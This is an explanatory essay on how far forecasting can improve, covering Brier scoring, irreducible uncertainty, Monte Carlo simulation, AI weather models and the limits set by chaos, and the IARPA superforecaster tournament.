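# How far superhuman forecasting could go: what data, computing and simulation can and cannot improve

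## What makes a forecast accurate, and what could improve it

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of an event as a number, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 15% chance that a government falls before June. The US Weather Bureau was trying out percentage forecasts of rain by 1950, and people have since made similar forecasts about elections, wars and the arrival of new technologies. A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and learning the outcome. For a rain forecast, that may be a few hours. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an ongoing test of AI forecasting with horizons from seven days to ten years.

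AI systems now roughly match the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of professional human forecasters finished ahead of the ten best bots, but by a margin that chance could easily explain.

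Researchers and writers disagree about whether AI can go much further. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think the error in such forecasts comes largely from chance in the events themselves, and that people are already close to the limit this sets. Daniel Reeves, who coauthored a 2010 study of prediction markets, writes in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that he expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things but only slightly superhuman at forecasting, at least over the next couple of years, because most events that people want to predict are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander gives roughly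 70-30 odds that AI forecasters will end up far better than top humans instead of levelling off near them. They disagree about how much forecasting error is impossible to remove, an amount that the usual way of scoring forecasts defines exactly.

### Scoring a probability

One outcome cannot show whether a 70% forecast was right, because a 70% chance allows for the event happening or not. A scoring rule therefore has to be applied to many forecasts, and it should not give forecasters a reason to report probabilities they don't believe. Brier (1950) observed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that a forecaster may find it easier to work out how to score well than to predict the weather.

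The Brier score, introduced in that paper, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 every time, so 0.25 is the usual mark of an uninformed forecaster. Brier added the squared gap for rain to the squared gap for no rain, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the score described here for yes-or-no events. Some older studies use his version.

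Suppose now that an event has a true chance p and the forecaster says f. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − f)². With probability 1 − p it does not happen and the score is f². The expected score is therefore p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which multiplies out to p − 2pf + f². Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

If an event has a true chance of 0.7 and a forecaster says 0.6, the expected Brier score is 0.21 + 0.01, or 0.22. The 0.01 is the forecaster's error, which a forecast of 0.7 would remove. The 0.21 is the irreducible uncertainty, p(1 − p), where p is the true chance. No forecast can remove it, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten.

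The formula also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe, because any difference between f and p adds to the squared error. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 therefore expects the best score from saying 0.7. If 0.7 is correct, an overconfident forecast of 100% scores 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30 on average, which is worse than the 0.25 for an overcautious 50%.

Irreducible uncertainty also varies from question to question. It peaks at 0.25 for an even chance and drops to 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Alexander suggests that the easiest sports question might be 90-10, because upsets happen, while the easiest geopolitical question could be 99-1 or beyond. A forecaster who moved from sport to geopolitics could therefore get a much lower Brier score without becoming more skilled. Comparing forecasters' scores is a fair test of skill only when they answer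 the same questions, or questions of known difficulty.

### Base rates and calibration

Few forecasters know p. The simplest substitute is a base rate, the frequency with which similar events have happened in the past. Brier's paper gives an example of ten rain forecasts, in which it rained three times. A forecaster who could not tell which days were more likely to be rainy would do best to say 0.3 every time, and would score 0.21 on the modern scale. If the long-run frequency in climate records had been 0.2, saying 0.2 every time would have scored 0.22, with the extra 0.01 again equal to (0.2 − 0.3)². The actual forecasts scored 0.095, much better than the best constant forecast, because they gave high chances of rain mostly on the days when it rained.

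Calibration is the separate question of whether stated probabilities match frequencies. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A table of 64 forecasts from the forecasting researcher Kolassa shows how to check this. Of the 12 events given a 75% chance, 9 happened, which is an exact match, but 2 of the 8 events given no chance also happened. With groups this small, luck would produce some mismatch even for a perfect forecaster, except in the group at zero, where a single event happening proves the forecast wrong.

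Murphy's 1973 split of the Brier score into three parts shows how much such mismatches worsen it, and *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the formula. The first part is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall base rate, which is 0.249 in Kolassa's table, where 30 of the 64 events happened. The formula then subtracts a credit for sorting the events into groups whose frequencies really differ (0.061) and adds a penalty for miscalibration (0.012). The result is 0.199, allowing for rounding. Perfect calibration would have improved the score by only 0.012. Better sorting could have improved it far more, but sorting requires information.

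*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) considers the extreme case of a forecast that never changes. For example, suppose two kinds of day are equally common, with a 90% chance of rain on one and a 10% chance on the other. A forecaster who cannot tell them apart says 50% every day. This forecast is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half of all days, and its expected score is 0.25. A forecaster who can tell them apart says 90% or 10% and has an expected score of 0.09. The difference of 0.16 comes entirely from information that the constant forecast leaves out. Adjusting the constant forecast afterwards could not recover that information, because every day received the same number.

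### How information lowers the limit

The phrase "true chance" is a problem in this example, because the score that looks irreducible is 0.25 to the forecaster who sees no difference between the days and 0.09 to the other. *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) explains that statisticians call uncertainty that more information could reduce epistemic, and the remainder aleatoric. But the line between them depends on what the forecaster can observe, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove by adding a further, hidden layer of facts. Suppose a new instrument divides the 90% days equally into days when rain is certain and days when its chance is 80%, and divides the 10% days equally into days when rain is impossible and days when its chance is 20%. A perfect forecaster's expected score then drops from 0.09 to 0.08, because better measurement has made 0.01 of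 the irreducible part removable.

Irreducible uncertainty is what no forecaster could predict from information obtainable at the time. "Obtainable" is imprecise, and may be more so in human affairs than in meteorology. A minister who has privately decided to resign can predict the resignation almost perfectly, but a newspaper reader cannot, and an AI system that reads every newspaper in the country may not do much better than that reader. Whether the minister's intention counts as obtainable depends partly on who is forecasting.

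Alexander imagines a prediction market that stands at 50% on an event that will happen, and asks what probability the best possible AI would give on average. He answers 54% if he models the AI's advantage on the lead of markets over simple statistics, 56% if on the lead of one elite team over other superforecasters, and 62% if on the lead of chess programs over human champions. By the same arithmetic, if the AI is calibrated and half of the events that the market puts at 50% do happen, those answers correspond to expected Brier scores of 0.23, 0.22 and 0.19, against the market's 0.25. Even the best of these scores is about three quarters of the market's. The inputs are rough, and Alexander says he guessed some of them, but they show that an AI could be "far beyond top humans" and still be far from knowing what will happen.

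### What simulation can do

Computers might improve forecasts by simulating the future thousands of times and estimating an event's probability from the results. This is the Monte Carlo method. *Stan Ulam, John von Neumann, and the Monte Carlo Method* (Eckhardt, 1987) traces it to 1946, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was playing solitaire while recovering from an illness. Ulam wanted to know the chance of winning a game of Canfield solitaire. After failing to calculate it by combinatorics, he wondered whether it would be more practical to lay out a hundred games and count the wins.

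The method needs a model, which is a set of rules for how one state of affairs leads to the next and how likely each possible step is. The computer draws random numbers to settle each uncertain step, follows the rules to the end and records whether the event happened, then repeats the process with new random numbers. After N runs, the estimated probability of the event is the share of runs in which it happened. John von Neumann planned the first electronic version in 1947, for neutrons in a fission device. Random digits would determine how far each neutron travelled and whether it scattered, was absorbed or split a nucleus. He estimated that the ENIAC computer would take about five hours to follow 100 neutrons through 100 collisions each.

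The estimate has a sampling error because another set of random numbers would have given a slightly different count. For a yes-or-no event, the typical size of this error is √(p(1 − p)/N). With p = 0.3, the error is about 0.046 after 100 runs and about 0.005 after 10,000. Reducing the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many runs, but the error still soon becomes too small to matter.

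Running the simulation more times does not correct a mistake in the model. If the model's rules imply a chance of 0.3 when the real chance is 0.4, more runs bring the estimate closer to 0.3, which is still wrong by 0.1. The expected Brier score shows how much each kind of error reduces accuracy.

| Number of runs | Typical sampling error | Expected Brier cost of sampling | Brier cost of a model wrong by 0.10 |
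|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.0021 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.00002 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0000002 | 0.01 |

With a hundred runs, a model error of this size reduces the forecast's accuracy nearly five times as much as sampling error does. Further runs add almost nothing, unless the event is so rare that a hundred runs would hardly ever produce it.

A model can have the right rules but still go wrong because the numbers in it come from too little data. In *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation*, Xie, Nelson and Barton (2020) study a network of queues in which the analyst has to estimate from records how often customers arrive and how long each takes to serve. They point out that more computing reduces the simulation error, but only more real-world data reduces the error in those inputs, which can be much larger than the simulation error. Their method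 estimates how much of the total error comes from the inputs, so an analyst can tell whether further runs are worthwhile.

A forecast can also fail because the model's equations are slightly wrong. *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, by Bradley, Frigg and colleagues, uses a simplified example of fish in a pond. A model computes next week's population from this week's, and its result differs from that of the true equation by at most 0.5% of the pond's maximum population per step. Because the exact starting population is unknown, the model is run from 1,024 slightly different starting values, and this set of runs is called an ensemble. When the model is exact, the ensemble gives betting odds that nobody can easily exploit. With the small error, almost all of the model's runs end the eighth week with the population below half the maximum, while almost all runs of the true equation end with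 it above half. Anyone who had offered bets at the model's odds would have lost heavily.

Of 2,047 repeats from different starting distributions, about a third went as badly as this one, another third diverged less, and in the rest the model stayed close to the truth. Philosophers of science disagree over whether the example has much bearing on real weather models, and Bradley and colleagues concede that they have no decisive argument that it does. The example does show that a small flaw in a model can produce a large error in a probability, and that the error can't be detected from the number of runs.

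### Four possible bottlenecks

Forecasts could be limited by too little information about the present, too few past cases to learn from, too little reasoning or computing, or irreducible uncertainty. Ulam's card game illustrates all four. A player who knows the rules but cannot work out the odds lacks computing, and running trial games on a machine will help. A spectator who has never learned the rules can only count how past games ended, and needs more of them. Once the cards are on the table, seeing some of the hidden ones would help more than any calculation of the general odds. And nobody can predict the order of the cards before a fair shuffle.

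Information about the present helps when the facts that decide an outcome already exist but the forecaster lacks them. Some AI companies expect to improve their forecasts this way. Mantic, a British startup, gives its system specialised, paywalled datasets, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Forecasters learn from past cases what present facts usually lead to. By the sampling formula, a base rate of 0.3 estimated from 20 comparable elections has a typical error of about 0.10, as large as that of the faulty model above. Reducing the error to 0.005 would take about 8,400 comparable, independent elections. A computer can simulate any number of elections, but the results repeat the assumptions built into the simulation. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same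 difficulty in training AI to forecast: similar events are sparse, and each outcome is a noisy training signal, because an unlikely outcome can follow even a good forecast.

A forecaster may also have the facts and the precedents but fail to put them together. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, and can ground almost every step of a forecast in explicit base rates where a person would rely on judgment. Alexander goes further, suggesting that someone who understood both AI and economics completely might find that chance plays almost no part in whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. If he is right, much of the uncertainty that people attribute to chance on such questions comes from incomplete reasoning.

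Irreducible uncertainty is the hardest of the four to measure, because nobody observes the true chance of a single event. When a forecaster's scores stop improving, the cause may be a real limit or a shortage of data, precedents or thought, and either would produce the same plateau. Researchers can tell these apart by adding data, precedents or thought one at a time and checking whether the scores improve. If forecasters with very different data and methods all stop improving at the same score, the case for a real limit is stronger, though they may all be missing the same fact.

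## Weather forecasting: gains from simulation, and the limit set by chaos

Weather is where computing has the best chance of improving forecasts. Physicists know the equations for how air moves and how heat and moisture affect it. Satellites, balloons and ground stations measure the atmosphere every day, and forecasters find out within days whether they were right. Political analysts have no comparable equations, measurements or feedback. If simulations still cannot predict the weather beyond a certain horizon, it is probably not because the equations are unknown.

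Meteorologists have run such simulations since the 1950s. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe the usual method. A computer lays a grid over the globe and solves approximate versions of the equations at every grid point, in time steps as short as a few seconds. It uses simplified estimates for clouds and other processes smaller than the grid spacing. Finer grids require much more computing. Selz and Craig's three-day simulations took 2,900 processor-core hours at a spacing of 20 km and 1.3 million at 2.5 km, even though they had enough computing time for only 5 runs at the finer spacing instead of 50.

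### Many runs from slightly different starts

A single simulation gives one future and no probability, so forecasters run a set of simulations, called an ensemble. The best-known ensemble belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose model is the usual standard of comparison.

The centre first estimates the current state of the atmosphere from new observations and its own previous forecast. Measurements have errors and gaps, so it repeats the estimate with random errors added to the observations to get 50 slightly different starting states. It then runs the model forward from each one, also varying the estimates for clouds and other small-scale processes, which are uncertain too. The probability of an event is the share of runs in which it happens, as in any Monte Carlo estimate. If it rains in Paris on Thursday in 35 of the 50 runs, the forecast is a 70%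 chance of rain, with a sampling error of about 6 percentage points.

The runs in an ensemble start close together and drift apart, and forecasters judge how much to trust the forecast by how fast the runs spread. Once the runs cover the season's normal range of weather, the ensemble gives about the same probabilities as historical records. Meteorologists call these historical base rates climatology, and a forecast that does no better has no skill.

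Selz and Craig (2026) point out in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that better estimates of the atmosphere's starting state and better models have steadily lengthened useful forecasts over the past 50 years. For tropical cyclones, the 20-year trend reported in Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) is roughly one extra day of warning per decade.

### Models that learn from past weather

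Since about 2022, neural networks have overtaken physics-based simulations on most measures of accuracy. Developers train a network on about 40 years of reconstructed global weather to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours later. They give it no equations. For longer forecasts, the network takes its own output as the next input. According to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026), a trained network runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a modern physics-based model.

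Early neural networks produced a single forecast, which tended to be blurred. If a storm might pass either north or south of a city, a network trained to minimize average error will predict a weak, spread-out area of wind between the two paths, which matches neither possibility. Forecasters who need probabilities want some runs with the storm to the north and some with it to the south.

GenCast, a Google DeepMind model, produces such runs using a method that also generates images. It takes the two most recent states of the atmosphere and a field of random noise. Guided by those two states, a network removes the noise in small steps until it reaches one possible state of the weather 12 hours later. GenCast feeds that state back in and repeats the process, so a 15-day forecast takes 30 rounds. Different noise produces a different run. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Alet and colleagues (2023) reported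 in *GenCast* that the model generates an ensemble of 15-day forecasts in 8 minutes. It had greater skill than ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets and was better at predicting extreme weather and the tracks of cyclones.

Other learned models add random noise inside the network and need no repeated denoising. One is AIFS-ENS, which ECMWF trained on the continuous ranked probability score, an extension of the Brier score to quantities such as temperature. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of staying below a threshold and what happened, added up over all possible thresholds. A blurred average scores badly when the real possibilities lie far apart. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) presents GenCast's successor, which belongs to the same broad family and varies its forecasts by randomly changing the network itself.

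Google DeepMind used that successor's design for its hurricane model, described in Nature in August 2026. Forecasters previously had to combine two kinds of simulation, because coarse global models best predict the large air currents that steer a storm, but only fine-grained local models could represent the processes near the core that affect its strength. Google DeepMind trained a single network on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and expert records of almost 5,000 past storms. For storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of track, strength and size were on average about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that would take a decade at the pace of the last 20 years.

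The model ran for the US National Hurricane Center during the 2025 season. In its first live test, Hurricane Erin, it beat the center's official forecast and several physics-based models over the first 72 hours, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune also noted that evacuation orders depend more on days three to five. Near the end of the season, TechSpot (2025) reported that the model had clearly outperformed national weather agencies' physics-based models in early evaluations. One season is a small sample, because a few unusual storms can change its average. The center's forecasters also used the model for Hurricane Melissa. According to Google DeepMind, the model predicted the storm's rapid strengthening and its landfall in Jamaica, which helped the center warn people in advance.

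Storm strength remains the harder problem for learned models in general. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) finds that these models persistently underestimate it. The storm records in the hurricane model's training data probably explain much of its better performance, because global weather data on a coarse grid smooth out a storm's core.

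Larger ensembles help with rare events. The hurricane model produced 50 runs per forecast in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. If a storm has a 1% chance of suddenly strengthening, there is a 60% chance that none of 50 runs will include it, but almost no chance that none of 1,000 will. Most of the extra day of warning came from learning more from old records, not from finer simulation or new instruments. The model's grid spacing is 28 km, far coarser than that of the specialised storm models, and Google DeepMind says it is still an open research question why the model works so well at this resolution.

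### How chaos limits a forecast

Learning cannot remove the error in the starting state, and in a chaotic system such errors grow exponentially. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, shows this with an idealised game of pinball. A ball moves without friction between three round disks and bounces off them perfectly. School geometry is enough to work out its path, so the only unknown is the ball's exact position.

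Suppose the ball is heading for a point on a disk that lies a distance b off the line through the disk's centre. If the disk has radius R and the ball meets the surface at an angle θ, then b = R sin θ. A small uncertainty db in the ball's path therefore becomes an uncertainty in the angle of dθ = db/(R cos θ). The bounce turns the ball through 2θ, so two almost identical paths leave the disk in directions that differ by 2dθ. By the time they have crossed the gap L to the next disk, they are at least 2L dθ apart. Because cos θ is never greater than 1,

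new uncertainty ≥ (2L/R) × old uncertainty

Heninger uses disks with a radius of 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, so uncertainty about the ball's position grows fivefold at each bounce. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. Of two paths that started an atom's width apart, one would hit the next disk in the centre and the other would miss it. Nobody can place a ball more precisely than an atom's width, because quantum mechanics makes its speed less certain as its position becomes more certain.

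The same reasoning gives a forecast horizon for any system whose errors grow at a constant rate. If an initial error e₀ grows as e₀ × exp(λt), it reaches the largest tolerable error E at

t = ln(E/e₀)/λ

In pinball, t is the number of bounces and λ is ln 5, or about 1.61. The forecast horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error, so measuring the starting state much more precisely extends the horizon only a little.

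| Initial uncertainty | Bounces before it reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about one atom) | 11.9 |

The measurement in each row is 1,000 times better than in the row above, which adds about 4.3 bounces (ln 1,000/ln 5). A faster computer adds none, because the computer already does the geometry correctly.

Something similar may explain why weather forecasts improved at a steady pace. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) suggests in a note that forecasts have improved linearly because computing power has grown exponentially, while the problem gets exponentially harder with each added day.

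### Lorenz's argument for a two-week limit

There is no fixed limit on how far ahead a pinball's path can be predicted until measurement reaches the scale of atoms, because each thousandfold improvement in precision adds the same number of bounces. If weather errors doubled once a day at every size, each thousandfold improvement would likewise add ten days to the forecast. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is harder to predict than this, because small errors grow faster than large ones.

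His argument rests on the many sizes of motion in the atmosphere, from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres across. An error in a small motion soon spoils the forecast of somewhat larger motions, which then spoil still larger ones. Small motions also change faster, so each step down in size takes less time than the one above it. With invented numbers, suppose that errors in ordinary storms take 7 days to spoil the forecast of the global pattern, that errors half that size take 3.5 days to spoil the forecast of the storms, and so on downward. The total is

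7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days

Measuring motions of the next smaller size extends the forecast horizon, but each extension is half as long as the one before. Even perfect measurement of everything except the very smallest motions would not extend the horizon past 14 days. Meteorologists often reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this stronger claim.

According to later research summarised by Selz and Craig, tiny errors grow fastest where moist air rises and forms clouds, and within 6 to 12 hours the forecast clouds bear no relation to the real ones. Waves in the air carry these errors outward. The errors then grow with the large weather systems until even planet-sized patterns are unpredictable, after about two weeks.

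The figure is older than Lorenz's paper and less exact than people often assume. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report that extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz later acknowledged that his own model left out important processes. More realistic simulations have given limits of about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics. Forecasts averaged over an ensemble can keep some skill until about day 23.

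Today's forecasts are still some way from any of these limits. Their starting errors are so large that they grow directly in the big weather systems, at a roughly constant rate. According to Selz and Craig, the butterfly effect would take over only once starting errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. Current single forecasts keep useful skill for nine or ten days on common measures. A study cited by Vonich and Hakim estimates that a tenfold reduction in starting errors would extend skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Better measurement could therefore add several days, but probably not several weeks.

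### Learned models and the missing butterfly

All of these estimates depend on physics-based simulations. If small errors grow faster in the simulations than in the real atmosphere, weather can be predicted further ahead than the estimates suggest. Learned models offer a partly independent check because they are trained on records of real weather.

Selz and Craig made the comparison in 2023 with Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, and ICON, a German physics-based model. They started both from the weather of 26 June 2021 and added errors to the starting state, either as large as those in current forecasts or 1,000 times smaller. With the larger errors, the two models behaved much alike. With the smaller errors, the ICON runs spread apart extremely fast in the first hours, as expected from Lorenz's argument. The Pangu runs spread at almost the same slow rate as with the larger errors,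 and after three days the variance of the winds across the runs was about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. Taken literally, the Pangu results would mean that good enough measurements could extend a forecast indefinitely, but Selz and Craig concluded that the model was wrong.

In a 2026 paper, Selz and Craig repeated the test with six learned models and measured how far ahead each could forecast as the starting error shrank in ten stages. ICON levelled off at 12 to 13 days. Pangu and another learned model, Aurora, kept improving with every reduction. GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, and NeuralGCM, which combines physics with learning, levelled off at roughly 15 to 17 days, but Selz and Craig traced this to noise from the computer's rounding of numbers. When they ran NeuralGCM on a different type of processor, the noise disappeared. None of the models reproduced the butterfly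 effect in a physically consistent way.

GenCast and the other ensemble models do somewhat better where it matters for ordinary forecasts. Chen and colleagues compared five-day runs of four of them with ECMWF's ensemble, all starting from the same date in June 2021. In all four, uncertainty moved from small patterns to large ones, and at large scales the runs diverged at a realistic rate. But NeuralGCM's ensemble began with too little uncertainty at small scales, and that uncertainty did not grow quickly, as it should have, to make up the shortfall. A single starting date is weak evidence for any general ranking of the models.

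Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that the same cause explains why a model can forecast so well and why it misses the butterfly effect. The training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions. A network trained on them learns the average influence of clouds and gusts on large weather systems without simulating each cloud, so it also avoids the errors that simulated clouds would introduce.

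One test of the idea used a much-studied set of equations in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at long intervals, predicted them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks of the same design given all the variables, at short intervals, behaved more like the true system, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather shows the same pattern. The version that forecasts in 24-hour steps has useful skill for 9.3 days. The version that uses one-hour steps has useful skill for only 2 days, but the way it spreads errors is much closer to what the physics requires. The Pangu comparison is weaker evidence by itself, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and can add errors of its own at each one.

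An earlier estimate was that forecasting weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, based on searching for a past day almost identical to today. Learned models manage with about 40 years because they can combine lessons from different days and places, and don't need to match the small details that make near-identical days so rare. Estimates of how many past examples a problem requires can therefore be too high by an enormous factor if they are based on a poor way of learning from those examples.

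Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that a learned model is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a physics-based one. But if their explanation is right, the lack of a butterfly effect in the learned model is poor evidence that the real atmosphere lacks one, because a network cannot learn how errors grow in motions that its training data never contained.

### A 30-day forecast made in hindsight

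Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit more directly. They tested whether any starting state would make GraphCast forecast the real weather accurately for a month. They ran a forecast from the usual estimate of the starting state, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how a small change to each number in the starting state would have altered the error. They then adjusted the numbers to reduce the error and repeated the process many times, first for two days of weather and then for longer and longer periods.

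For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjusted states cut the error at day 10 by 86% on average, and every forecast improved by at least 77%. For 61 of those starting times, with the states fitted over 32 days, the forecasts had useful skill for 27.5 days and statistically detectable skill for 33.

None of this skill was available in advance, because the procedure uses the very weather it is predicting. Vonich and Hakim say that nobody yet has a way to find such starting states in real time. A small part of the correction recurred from day to day, but almost all of the improvement was specific to each date. When they added the average correction to every starting state, the error over 30 days fell by only 1 to 2%, and even that average came from the same year's outcomes.

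The experiment could still show that the atmosphere is predictable in principle for a month, if the adjusted states were closer to the truth than the original estimates. The adjustments were about as large as the errors that meteorologists expect in such estimates, and on average they strengthened the tropical circulation, which other evidence suggests was too weak in the original data. But a starting state contains millions of adjustable numbers, so the procedure may also have found values that cancel GraphCast's own mistakes. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather. Pangu's error at day 4 fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. The test understates the improvement somewhat because Pangu could use only part of the adjusted information, but the gap is large.

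In a follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the known outcome. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so a good fit in hindsight doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was at fault. They then adjusted both together, accepting a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu's forecast. This narrowed the gap between the two models' gains from 64% to 10%, so the method may in time produce better estimates of past weather, though it works only on weather that has already happened.

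Vonich and Hakim think their results best fit an atmosphere in which small errors affect large patterns only weakly. Selz and Craig's simulations suggest the opposite. A forecast that was issued four weeks before the weather it describes and showed useful skill would be much stronger evidence than either.

### Does chaos limit a superintelligence?

Heninger and Johnson extend the argument from weather to intelligence in general. They imagine a superintelligence with unlimited reasoning and computing that still has to obey the laws of physics. It could not measure the present state of a chaotic system perfectly, and the remaining error would grow until the forecast was useless. Beyond that point, extra intelligence would not help. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a machine cannot beat them.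 In chess, it was possible to play much better than the best humans, and computers have outplayed them since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan through more than a few bounces, so even the best possible player is limited.

This argument is hard to dispute as a claim about predicting particular events, but it is weaker as a claim about skill. Critics of the pinball essay objected that the 12-bounce limit applies to a ball nobody is touching and does not set a maximum score for a player with flippers. The argument also applies to people, who have built cities and eradicated smallpox without being able to predict chaotic systems. Showing that AI will gain little would require evidence that people have already found most of the predictable patterns, and chaos theory does not provide it. Researchers can estimate in days how much further weather forecasts could extend, but the remaining room for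 improvement in forecasting social events is much less certain.

Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that averages can stay predictable when individual events do not. For example, we can predict that July in Chicago will be warmer than January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. A superintelligence might find statistical patterns of this kind that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, however, the averages also shift unpredictably. Even when an average is stable, it isn't enough to forecast a single day, because knowing that it rains on 30% of July days doesn't make it possible to predict which ones.

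People can also plan so that what they can't predict matters less. Heninger describes how professional pinball players avoid the disks, where the ball's path is chaotic, by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it up a ramp that returns it to them. Similarly, a coastal city can restrict building on low ground without knowing when the next hurricane will arrive. An AI system that planned this way could achieve much more than we would expect from its forecasts of particular events.

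Control can replace prediction. A system that is sensitive to tiny disturbances is also sensitive to tiny deliberate pushes, and engineers use fast feedback to hold unstable machines steady without forecasting their motion far ahead. But they have to keep measuring and correcting. AI Impacts makes this point about cloud seeding, which can influence the weather only if whoever does it responds every day to new errors. An AI that lost contact with a chaotic system would therefore soon lose control of it.

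These replies matter greatly for what a superintelligence could do, but less for how well it could answer a forecasting question. Someone who controls an outcome can predict it, as a minister who has decided to resign can predict the resignation. A forecaster in a tournament usually has no such control and cannot swap a hard question for an easier one. If the question is whether a hurricane will strike Florida in a given week next September, the best possible answer today is close to the historical frequency, adjusted for slow influences such as ocean temperature.

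## The US intelligence forecasting tournament: how accurate superforecasters are

Political forecasters rely on judgment because no equations can predict events such as a prime minister losing office. The most thorough test of that judgment is a tournament that US intelligence agencies funded from 2011 to 2015. AI forecasters are now usually compared with its best performers, known as superforecasters.

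The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for those agencies, started the tournament after a National Academy of Sciences report on the quality of intelligence analysis recommended systematically recording the accuracy of analysts' forecasts. Five university-based teams recruited forecasters and competed to produce the most accurate predictions by collecting and combining their probabilities. Each team built its own platform but asked the same questions, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. IARPA stopped funding the other four teams after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) reports that the project ended with over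 9,000 participants and 600 questions.

IARPA chose the questions. One asked whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012, another whether Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt by the end of November 2011. Of the 199 questions in the first two years, 150 had a yes-or-no answer, and most of the others offered three to five options. The questions stayed open for 109 days on average, with a range of 2 to 418 days. Forecasters could change their probabilities at any time before a question closed.

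IARPA scored the teams on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale and averaged the scores across days and questions. A forecaster who reached the right answer early therefore did better than one who reached it in the last week.

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. Their average score was 0.30 on the 0-to-2 scale, compared with 0.53 for giving every option the same probability. They were on the right side of 50% on three quarters of the days, compared with 47% for chance. They were not typical of the public, since all had at least a bachelor's degree and they did about as well as MIT students on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers. Researchers who report that superforecasters beat "regular" forecasters are comparing them with this group.

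### Finding the best forecasters

If forecasters did well in one year by luck, they should fall back towards the average in the next. To test this, Mellers and colleagues picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart, on average, over the remaining 174 questions.

For the second year, the project put its 60 top performers, roughly the best 2%, into five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that they kept their lead and beat every other group by a wide margin. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend that anyone with the resources do much the same, starting with thousands of forecasters, asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping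 the top 2%.

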